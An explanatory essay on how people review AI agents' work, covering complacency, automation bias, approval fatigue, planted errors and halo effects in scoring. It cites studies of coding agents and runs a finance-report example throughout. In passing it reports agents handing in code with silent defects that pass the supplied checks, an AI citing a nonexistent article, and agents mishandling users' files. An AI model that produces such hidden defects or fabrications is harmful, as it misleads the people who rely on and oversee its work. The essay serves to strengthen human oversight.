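This fits the psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory that people who must justify themselves think harder when they don't know their audience's opinion, and drift towards it when they know it. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* applied the theory to students who expected to defend their ratings to one of their professors, but a control group in that study raised doubts about Tetlock's conclusions on how accountability shifts decisions. Still, other research has also found that the audience matters, so Speer developed a questionnaire that measures the pressure from different audiences separately.

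The finance manager should explain her scores to someone who has not revealed an opinion of the agent, rather than to the director who bought it and praises it in meetings. She should do this before she hears anyone else's score. Tetlock also found that people may defend a decision they have already made, so she should know before she starts reading that she will have to give reasons.

The reasons should point to something a colleague can check. For example, he can look up the invoice if the reason is "The freight explanation on page two cites an invoice for a different supplier." He should send the score back if the reason only repeats the agent's reputation, as in "The agent is usually reliable on freight."

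## Reading plausible work closely enough to find its errors

A reviewer can base a score only on what she noticed. Suppose two managers each give a budget report nine out of ten for accuracy, although it cites an invoice from the wrong supplier to explain freight costs. One manager never opened the invoice, while the other saw the mismatch and decided it was minor. A stricter rubric for wrong citations would help the second manager but not the first, who didn't notice the error.

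To find out whether reviewers miss errors or notice them but score too generously, a company can plant errors in the work and ask reviewers to list what they found next to each score. A reviewer who doesn't list the planted error failed to notice it. If she lists it and still gives a high score, she scored too generously.

### Why people miss errors in a machine's work

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that failures get through. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system checked for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had stayed equally reliable throughout were much worse at catching its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. But when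 watching for faults was their only job, people caught the failures well with either system. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on having other work to do, as the finance manager always has.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when better evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some people in a simulated flight a computer aid that was usually right. Those people missed events the aid didn't mention and followed its advice even when fully accurate instruments showed it was wrong. People without the aid monitored better. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that automated aids influenced people more on difficult tasks, so the bias may be strongest when reviewers are least able to resist it.

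People also miss things because they are rare, whether or not a machine is involved. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the best-known demonstration of this low-prevalence effect, in which people searched simulated baggage for forbidden items. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of forbidden items they missed rose about fourfold.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from non-targets barely changed, but the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes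 the misses to drifting attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people, though both explanations could be true. These experiments used pictures and letters, so they don't show how large the effect is for someone reading a budget report.

### Thirty-six people and a faulty coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with an AI agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the AI had been right several times. Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of these, for example, discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

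The researchers then had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the other two, it failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

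They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four out of six tasks, so the rarity of errors can't explain the misses.

People's confidence ratings barely indicated whether the work they handed in still had a defect. People handed in work with a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

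Most participants did check the work. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| Step reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 29 of the 43 failures, they didn't check anything specific to the task. Some reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five other failures, participants had evidence of the defect on their screens but didn't understand what it meant.

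People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reading finds more errors. People also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judges reviewers by clicks and comments could end up rewarding reviewers who miss more defects.

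People with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than people with less.

The fix rate rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain some of the gain, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

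People seemed to be more alert only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The defects also differed greatly in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall fix rate of 39% is a poor guide to how many errors people miss in ordinary work.

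### Effort, money and attitudes to AI

If rejecting a piece of work means having to correct it, a reviewer has a reason to accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure given with each table was right. The researchers had prepared the figures but presented them as extracted by an AI. They scored the last seven judgments, four of which involved a wrong figure.

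Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task. Whether the extra effort is harmful, as the paper presents it, depends on which mistake is worse. For the finance manager, it is a missed error, so she should be able to flag a report without having to correct it. Beck and colleagues suggest having someone else make the corrections.

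A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. The bonus was small and most workers couldn't win it, so a better incentive might work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. But incentives can't give workers knowledge they lack, and workers caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, compared with 82% of errors such as swapped digits.

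Workers also judged the last seven figures about equally well whether the AI's first three had all been right or all wrong. Their general attitude to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so making a reviewer more suspicious might not make her more accurate. They also had no group working without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because the figures supposedly came from an AI.

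### When people approve everything

Agents also ask for permission while they work, for instance to run a command or delete a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that checking an agent's code and approving its actions are separate jobs, and that little is known about whether people who do one carefully also do the other carefully.

Answering many permission requests can lead to approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe.

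Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad.

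Some users give up on approving agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a user who lets an agent run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

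### Do experienced users supervise better or just less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, those with fewer than 50 sessions, automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or its user steps in.

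Anthropic interprets this as a better strategy. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which may protect them better than clicking through requests they barely read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. An AI model rated how well users understood their tasks, and the agent took about 12 actions per instruction for experts, compared with five for novices. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, users who understand their task may not have months of experience with an agent, and the evidence of success included passing tests, which code with silent defects can also pass.

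The same habits could reflect complacency. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. The rise in interruptions doesn't settle the matter, because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and some may have changed a default setting they disliked.

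People also interrupt agents over problems they can see. The most common reasons were that the agent needed missing information or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users have no reason to interrupt when an error is silent, so experienced users could be better at redirecting an agent without being better at catching its hidden mistakes. That would fit with *Looks Fine to Me*, which found that experience with agents made no difference to finding defects. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant silent errors in agents' work and compare how many new and experienced users find.

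### Fewer bad reports, but a worse estimate

Even if the finance manager becomes complacent, a better agent may still leave her company with fewer bad reports. For example, a new version might cut the agent's error rate from 10% to 2%, while her detection rate falls from 80% to 40% because errors are rare and she trusts the agent more.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports out of 200 | 20 | 4 |
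| Errors she finds | 16 | 1.6 |
| Errors that slip through | 4 | 2.4 |
| Error rate she sees | 8% | 0.8% |
| True error rate as a multiple of what she sees | 1.25 | 2.5 |

With the new agent, fewer errors get past the manager, although she misses a larger share of the errors it makes. Even if she stopped reading its reports, four bad ones would go out each month, the same number as when she carefully reviewed the old agent's work. In her 33 hours of reading a month, she used to find an error about every two hours and now finds one about every 21, so it is reasonable for her to spend less time reading.

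But she now knows less about the agent. If she assumes she finds every error, she will expect about 1.6 bad reports a month from letting the agent send them unsigned. She will get four. In about one month in five she will find no errors (0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2), and she may conclude that the agent has stopped making them. Underestimating the errors matters most if the remaining ones are expensive, since four wrong payments could cost more than 20 misleading comments.

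### Reviewing less, but more closely

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. A sandbox is a closed-off area where an agent can act freely but do little damage. It works only if someone has set it up correctly. Users can also approve a plan instead of each step. They are willing to reject plans, which suggests that they read them, but the agent may still skip steps in an approved plan.

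The same idea applies to finished work. Suppose 50 of the 200 reports involve new suppliers or large overspends, and those 50 contain three of the four errors. The manager could spend 40 minutes on each of those 50 instead of ten minutes on every report, for the same 33 hours. If the closer reading catches 80% of the errors in them, she finds 2.4 errors instead of 1.6. Errors are also more common in that group, at 6%, which should help her stay alert. She should still sample the other 150 at random, in case she has misjudged where the risk is.

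When she does read a report closely, she could form her own view before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

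The manager can check the report without redoing all of it. Before opening the agent's version, she can look at the ledger and write down which differences need explaining and what evidence would support each explanation. That would also address the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people checked work without asking what could be wrong with that particular piece. One participant, by contrast, noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, so he tested it himself and found that the code failed.

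### Planted errors and breaks

Planted errors can keep a reviewer alert as well as test her. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare target letter among similar ones. They mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and revealed it after the student answered. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In the version that tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

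The benefit didn't spread to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. If her colleague plants only wrong totals, the manager will probably get better at finding them but still overlook missing explanations. He should vary the errors and keep a list so he can remove them before the reports go out. Planting ten errors in otherwise sound reports would raise the share of faulty reports from 2% to 7%.

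Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies tested in an earlier series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each scan.

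Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. The colleague should therefore tell the manager which planted errors she missed, and not congratulate her on every sound report she passes.

The evidence that breaks help is indirect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that people can't sustain full attention for hours and get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. The fall in refusals after 50 requests in Anthropic's experiment fits that pattern. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, but neither they nor the experiments above tested whether rest or rotation helps people find errors in an agent's work.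 Spreading the reading over the month takes the manager little extra effort, and she can check whether it works by comparing how many planted errors she finds in the first and last reports of each sitting.

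## Scoring separate qualities separately

A reviewer who finds an error still has to decide how much it matters. Suppose the finance manager opens an invoice and sees that the agent has blamed an overspend on the wrong supplier. The totals are correct and the commentary reads well, so she considers it a good report with one slip and scores its explanations 6 out of 10. She might have given the same explanations a 3 in a clumsy report, a difference caused by the halo effect.

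Thorndike found the effect in ratings of military personnel. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. At a correlation of 0.51, a cadet in the top half for physique has about a 67% chance of being in the top half for intelligence too. It is hard to believe that physique and intelligence are so closely related, though bright people may well make better leaders. In a passage reproduced in CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition*, Thorndike attributed the correlations to raters forming one opinion of the whole person, as "rather good or rather inferior", and letting it colour every score.

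Raters don't seem to notice that they do this. In a later experiment, students watched an interview with a college instructor who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version were more likely to call his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and believed that his irritating traits had made them like him less. So asking the manager to keep the qualities separate in her head probably won't be enough.

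### How a four becomes a pass

Suppose a budget report deserves the scores in the middle column below, and the company rejects reports that score under 5 on any quality. The manager scores each quality halfway between what it deserves and her overall impression, which is the average of the three deserved scores.

| | Deserved score | Score she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the figures | 9 | 8.2 |
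| Clarity of the commentary | 9 | 8.2 |
| Support for the explanations | 4 | 5.7 |
| Average | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The report passes, although it should have failed because of its explanations. It would have passed with any weight above 0.3 on the overall impression. Her average is exactly right, so a check for leniency would not reveal the error. Her scores also understate the weakness, because the gap between the best and worst qualities has shrunk from 5 points to 2.5. A developer who used them to decide what to fix might not improve the explanations.

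### True halo and illusory halo

Scores for different qualities can be correlated because the qualities themselves are. For example, an agent that reads every invoice will probably get both its figures and its explanations right. Psychologists call this correlation true halo, and they call any extra correlation that the reviewer adds illusory halo.

Giving raters work whose true scores are known can help separate real correlations between qualities from those the raters introduce. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* describes a test in which people rated sets of videotaped performances that varied widely in how strongly the qualities were correlated. The correlations in people's ratings varied much less, and differed reliably only when the differences between sets were extreme. This suggests that much of the pattern came from the raters.

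However, subtracting the true correlation from the observed one is a poor measure of illusory halo. Several studies that did this found "negative halo", where the ratings correlated less than the true scores. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* shows that this can happen even when raters let a general impression affect all their scores, if they are also inaccurate in other ways. Suppose the true scores for figures and explanations each have a variance of 1 and correlate 0.8. A reviewer adds random error to each score, also with a variance of 1, which cuts the correlation to 0.4 (0.8 ÷ 2). Her general impression then adds the same amount to both scores, with a variance of 0.5, which raises the correlation to 0.52 (1.3 ÷ 2.5). That is still well below 0.8, so the subtraction gives negative halo even though her general impression affected both scores.

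Another proposal was to use statistics to remove the overall rating from the separate scores. *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* argues that this inevitably also removes some real differences. An agent that is good at everything would lose the credit it had earned for each quality.

With agents, a company can measure illusory halo more directly. It takes 20 reports and makes two versions of each, with the same figures, explanations and invoices, but with polished wording in one and clumsy wording in the other. Each reviewer sees only one version of a report. If support for the explanations averages 5.7 in the polished versions and 4.5 in the clumsy ones, the difference of 1.2 points is illusory halo, because the support is identical. (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar design to look for halo in AI models' own judgments.)

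### Why some researchers rejected the textbook view

For most of the twentieth century, textbooks treated halo as a common and harmful rating error that inflates the correlations between scores for different qualities. In a 1981 review, William Cooper distinguished true halo, which reflects qualities that really do occur together, from illusory halo, which he traced to several causes. For example, raters who have seen too little of someone's work fill the gaps with their beliefs about which qualities usually go together.

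In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Kevin Murphy, Robert Jako and Rebecca Anhalt argued that every major element of the textbook view of halo was wrong or problematic, including the assumptions that halo is common and that it does harm. Balzer and Sulsky had already complained in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992) that researchers did not agree on what "halo" meant.

Halo isn't a stable habit of particular raters either. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured whether people who showed more halo on one occasion also showed more on another. The stability coefficient averaged only 0.20 when the behaviour they were rating changed, and was 0.18 when the people being rated changed too. So a company can't measure the finance manager's halo once and subtract it from her scores for the rest of the year.

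These objections are strongest against studies that infer halo from correlations alone. They don't apply to the test with two versions of each report, because both versions are written to deserve the same score for support. The claim that halo does no harm has some merit, because a general impression sometimes makes scores more accurate.

### When a general impression helps

Suppose again that true scores for two qualities have a variance of 1, and that a reviewer's evidence about each contains random error with the same variance. If the qualities correlate 0.8, evidence about one also helps her estimate the other. To estimate the first quality, she should give a weight of 0.40 to the evidence about it and 0.24 to the evidence about the second. If they correlate 0.2, the second weight should be 0.05.

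| How she judges one quality | Average squared error if the qualities correlate 0.8 | Average squared error if they correlate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the evidence about that quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leans on the other quality as if they correlate 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The same habit reduces her error by a fifth in one case and increases it by about 15% in the other. It reduces her error only if the true correlation is above about 0.46. It also becomes useless as the direct evidence improves. A manager who has compared every total with the ledger knows whether the figures are right, and she can't learn anything more about them from the commentary.

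So halo will do more harm with agents than with employees if agents' skills are less closely related or easier to check directly. The accounting system's log makes some direct checks easy, but it is harder to establish whether the skills are less closely related.

### Do an agent's skills go together?

People who are good at one task are usually good at related tasks, and AI models that are better at one thing also tend to be better at others. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed how 29 language models performed on 27 tasks and found that three broad factors explained most of the differences between the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes improvements in mathematics, coding and scientific research to the same advances in reasoning. A manager choosing between two agents can therefore learn something about one skill from another.

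Tasks that are easy for a person may not be easy for a given agent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether the problems people find hard are also hard for an early version of ChatGPT. They gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and had adults recruited online answer the same problems. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But the share of people who failed a problem explained only about 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT solved it. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people. That model is obsolete, but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also struggled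 with office tasks that people found easy.

### How people generalise from one AI task to another

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on these problems, and 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find hard. Predicted success fell half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), although ChatGPT's actual success barely varied with how hard people find a problem. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

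This inference would be correct for a person. Suppose a good mathematician fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak one fails it 20% of the time, so a failure is ten times as likely to come from the weak one. On a hard problem, the good one might fail 60% of the time and the weak one 90%, so a failure is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the weak one. But if an AI fails a fifth of problems at every level of difficulty, its failures on easy problems are no more revealing than its failures on hard ones.

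The same reasoning can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people delegated each of 60 problems to a human or an AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. Using humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI did all 20.

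When the AI had a name and was presented as humanlike, 34% of people used it for everything and 55% chose the best split. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is still a reason to leave out the agent's first name when asking a manager which jobs to give it.

Strange mistakes can also make people trust an AI less than they should. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some reflected a misunderstanding of the question that a person might have, while others reflected odder ones. Among parents who saw the more understandable errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd errors. The chatbot was highly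 accurate overall, so its odd errors were a poor guide to its other answers.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, so they generalise only between some questions. When they did change it, they could be badly misled. For example, after seeing that one model had correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, people became more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question, which it got wrong.

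From these examples, Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict how people would generalise, then compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best if a user would rely on a model whenever she thought it more than 50% likely to be right. They fitted GPT-4 worst if she required 99%, because people became overconfident about it. The second result is weak evidence, since all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. But a manager deciding whether reports can go out without her sign-off is closer to the 99% case, so the result is worth checking with current agents.

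Expectations carry over between unrelated tasks too. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively and varied the order of the tasks. For every 10 percentage points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over seems reasonable (the researchers consider any irrational), because someone who knows nothing about a system can learn something from its performance elsewhere. But people corrected their beliefs within each task at only about half the rate that the evidence justified, so a mistaken starting point would last.

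Some evidence suggests that people expect an AI's skills to be more closely related than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people estimated how another person or an AI would score on trivia about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Their estimates correlated more strongly across topics for the AI than for a person, even among participants who saw the actual scores after each round. The actual scores showed similar correlations for AI and people. However, the researchers had chosen AI systems that matched the people's performance on each topic, so the study shows what people expect of AI but not how strongly its skills are correlated in general.

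*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the idea that uneven skills reduce people's reliance on AI beyond the effect of the number of errors. In the study, 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success earned them $0.50. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail on complex ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could still be about three cents, roughly the same as the effect of two extra errors.

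The tool's errors in that experiment also followed an obvious pattern. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, and people saw a summary at the end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may cope with uneven skills when they can see where the weaknesses are. A manager could make an agent's weaknesses visible by recording its error rate separately for each kind of report. If the agent has handled 50 departmental budgets well, she should still check its first project budgets as if it were new to the work.

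The halo effect probably does more harm with agents than with people when a manager generalises from one kind of task to another. Within a single report this is less clear, because nobody has measured how strongly accurate figures go with well-supported explanations in agents' reports compared with analysts' reports. But the manager can check each quality separately, so she has little to gain from guessing one from another.

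### One quality at a time

The manager can score the explanations in every report before she scores any report for clarity. By the time she returns to the first report, she will have read many others and will probably remember less of her earlier opinion of it. Scoring three qualities this way means opening each report two extra times. At two minutes per opening, that would add about three hours for the 50 riskiest reports and 13 hours for all 200, so she should probably use this method only for the riskiest ones.

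Scoring qualities separately works better if the manager can't see material that might influence her. Researchers who compare computer-written text have hidden such material from raters for years. In the competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), people rated how natural each text sounded without seeing the data it was meant to express, so they couldn't mark it down for getting the facts wrong. In a separate exercise, raters who could see the data judged overall quality. The organisers chose this arrangement to minimise the correlation between the two ratings, following *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), which had also collected ratings of each quality separately. A lower correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were more accurate, since some of the lost agreement could have been true halo, a real correlation between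 the qualities themselves.

A company can also have a different reviewer score each quality. For the budget reports, a program can compare the totals with the ledger, an accounts clerk can check the explanations against the invoices, and someone from another department can judge whether the commentary is clear. None of them should see the others' scores. The clerk could work from a plain list of explanations and invoice numbers, because a well-written report might otherwise impress the clerk too and recreate the halo effect.

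Comparing the two arrangements gives a rough idea of how much halo there was. If one person's scores for explanations and clarity correlate 0.7, but the scores of two separate people correlate 0.3, illusory halo probably accounts for much of the gap. When the scoring is divided, though, nobody may notice that parts of the report don't fit together, such as commentary that praises savings in a department that overspent, so one person still has to read the whole report at the end.

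### Tying scale points to behaviour

The halo effect can distort a score more when the score has no clear meaning. If "6 out of 10 for explanations" could describe almost anything, a good impression of the agent can easily turn a 4 into a 6. Behaviourally anchored scales, which tie points to examples of conduct, make this harder.

Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall developed the method in 1963 for rating nurses. One group of people who know the job names the qualities that matter and writes examples of good and bad conduct for each. Another group receives the examples without labels and decides which quality each one illustrates. The designers discard any example that people assign to different qualities. Judges then score how good or bad each remaining example is, and the designers keep those on which the scores agree. A scale for the finance agent could look like this:

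| Score | Support for the explanations |
|---|---|
| 9 | Every explanation cites an invoice with the right supplier, amount and month |
| 7 | The invoices support every explanation, but one reference has a typing error |
| 5 | The invoices support every large difference, but the agent guessed the cause of a small one |
| 3 | The explanation of a large difference cites the wrong supplier |
| 1 | The report cites an invoice that doesn't exist |

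With this scale, the manager would find it hard to give a 6 to the report that blamed the wrong supplier.

Landy and Farr concluded in 1980 that changing the format of the rating scale did little to improve ratings of employees. Much of that research judged scales by signs such as halo and leniency in the ratings, so it may have missed some gains in accuracy. But no rating form can help a manager who hasn't looked at the work being rated, such as an invoice.

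Anchors may be more useful for rating agents than they were for rating nurses. A supervisor filling in an annual form has to remember months of conduct, and her general impression may shape what she remembers. The finance manager has the report and the invoices in front of her and can compare them with the examples. No trial has tested whether this makes her scores more accurate.

### Leaving the overall verdict until last

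A rater's general impression seems to be the main source of illusory halo. In *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) compared three explanations: that an overall impression affects every score, that one striking quality does, and that raters fail to tell the qualities apart. The overall impression explained their results best, which supports scoring the separate qualities before giving an overall verdict.

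Daniel Kahneman tried scoring qualities separately in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall ratings of recruits had predicted their later performance poorly, so he had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive judgment was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. The reform changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come partly from more structured interviews and not just from delaying the overall judgment.

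In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony later turned the idea into a procedure for business decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. Decision-makers first agree on a handful of qualities to assess. They score each one independently, on its own evidence, and discuss the overall decision only when they can see all the scores. They may stop early if they discover something that settles the matter, such as fraud. One venture capital firm adopted the protocol partly because an impressive product demonstration could make its staff think better of a start-up's managers. The staff said the protocol saved time and had led to several better decisions, but the article says that measurable effects would take years to assess.

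For a budget report, the manager would score the figures, the explanations and the clarity in turn, and write no overall judgment, such as "good report," until she had finished. She should then compare the three scores rather than just average them, because an average of 7.3 would hide a 4 for explanations, just as the halo effect would.

The separate scores will influence the manager's final verdict. Hosking and colleagues compared people who checked AI-written answers for a list of specific errors with people who only gave an overall score. The overall scores of those who had checked correlated more strongly with the errors on the list. That is an improvement if the list covers what matters, but if it leaves something out, the manager may overlook it in her overall verdict too. A colleague should therefore score the few reports that she reads each month without the rubric to look for gaps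 in it.

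## Setting how high or low the scores run

A manager who scores figures, explanations and clarity one at a time can still score all three too high (leniency), too low (severity) or too close to the middle of the scale (central tendency). For example, a reviewer who gives nearly every budget report a 5 or a 6 will send back good reports along with bad ones if the pass mark is 7, and will let nearly all of them through if it is 5.

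Middle scores often take the least effort to give. If a form asks for written reasons whenever a score is above 8 or below 3, a tired reviewer can save time by giving scores from 3 to 8. Tiredness is a weaker explanation for leniency, because supervisors admit to inflating ratings on purpose.

### Why managers inflate ratings of people

For a 1987 study, Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia interviewed 60 executives about how they appraised their staff. The executives described raising scores to avoid a confrontation, to secure a pay rise for someone or to keep a damaging judgment out of an employee's file. Some had given a poor performer a good rating so that another department would take the person. The executives also described lowering scores, for example to teach a rebellious subordinate a lesson.

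Managers also benefit from high ratings, because weak staff make their supervisor look ineffective. Adler and colleagues add that most organisations do little to reward accurate ratings or penalise inflated ones.

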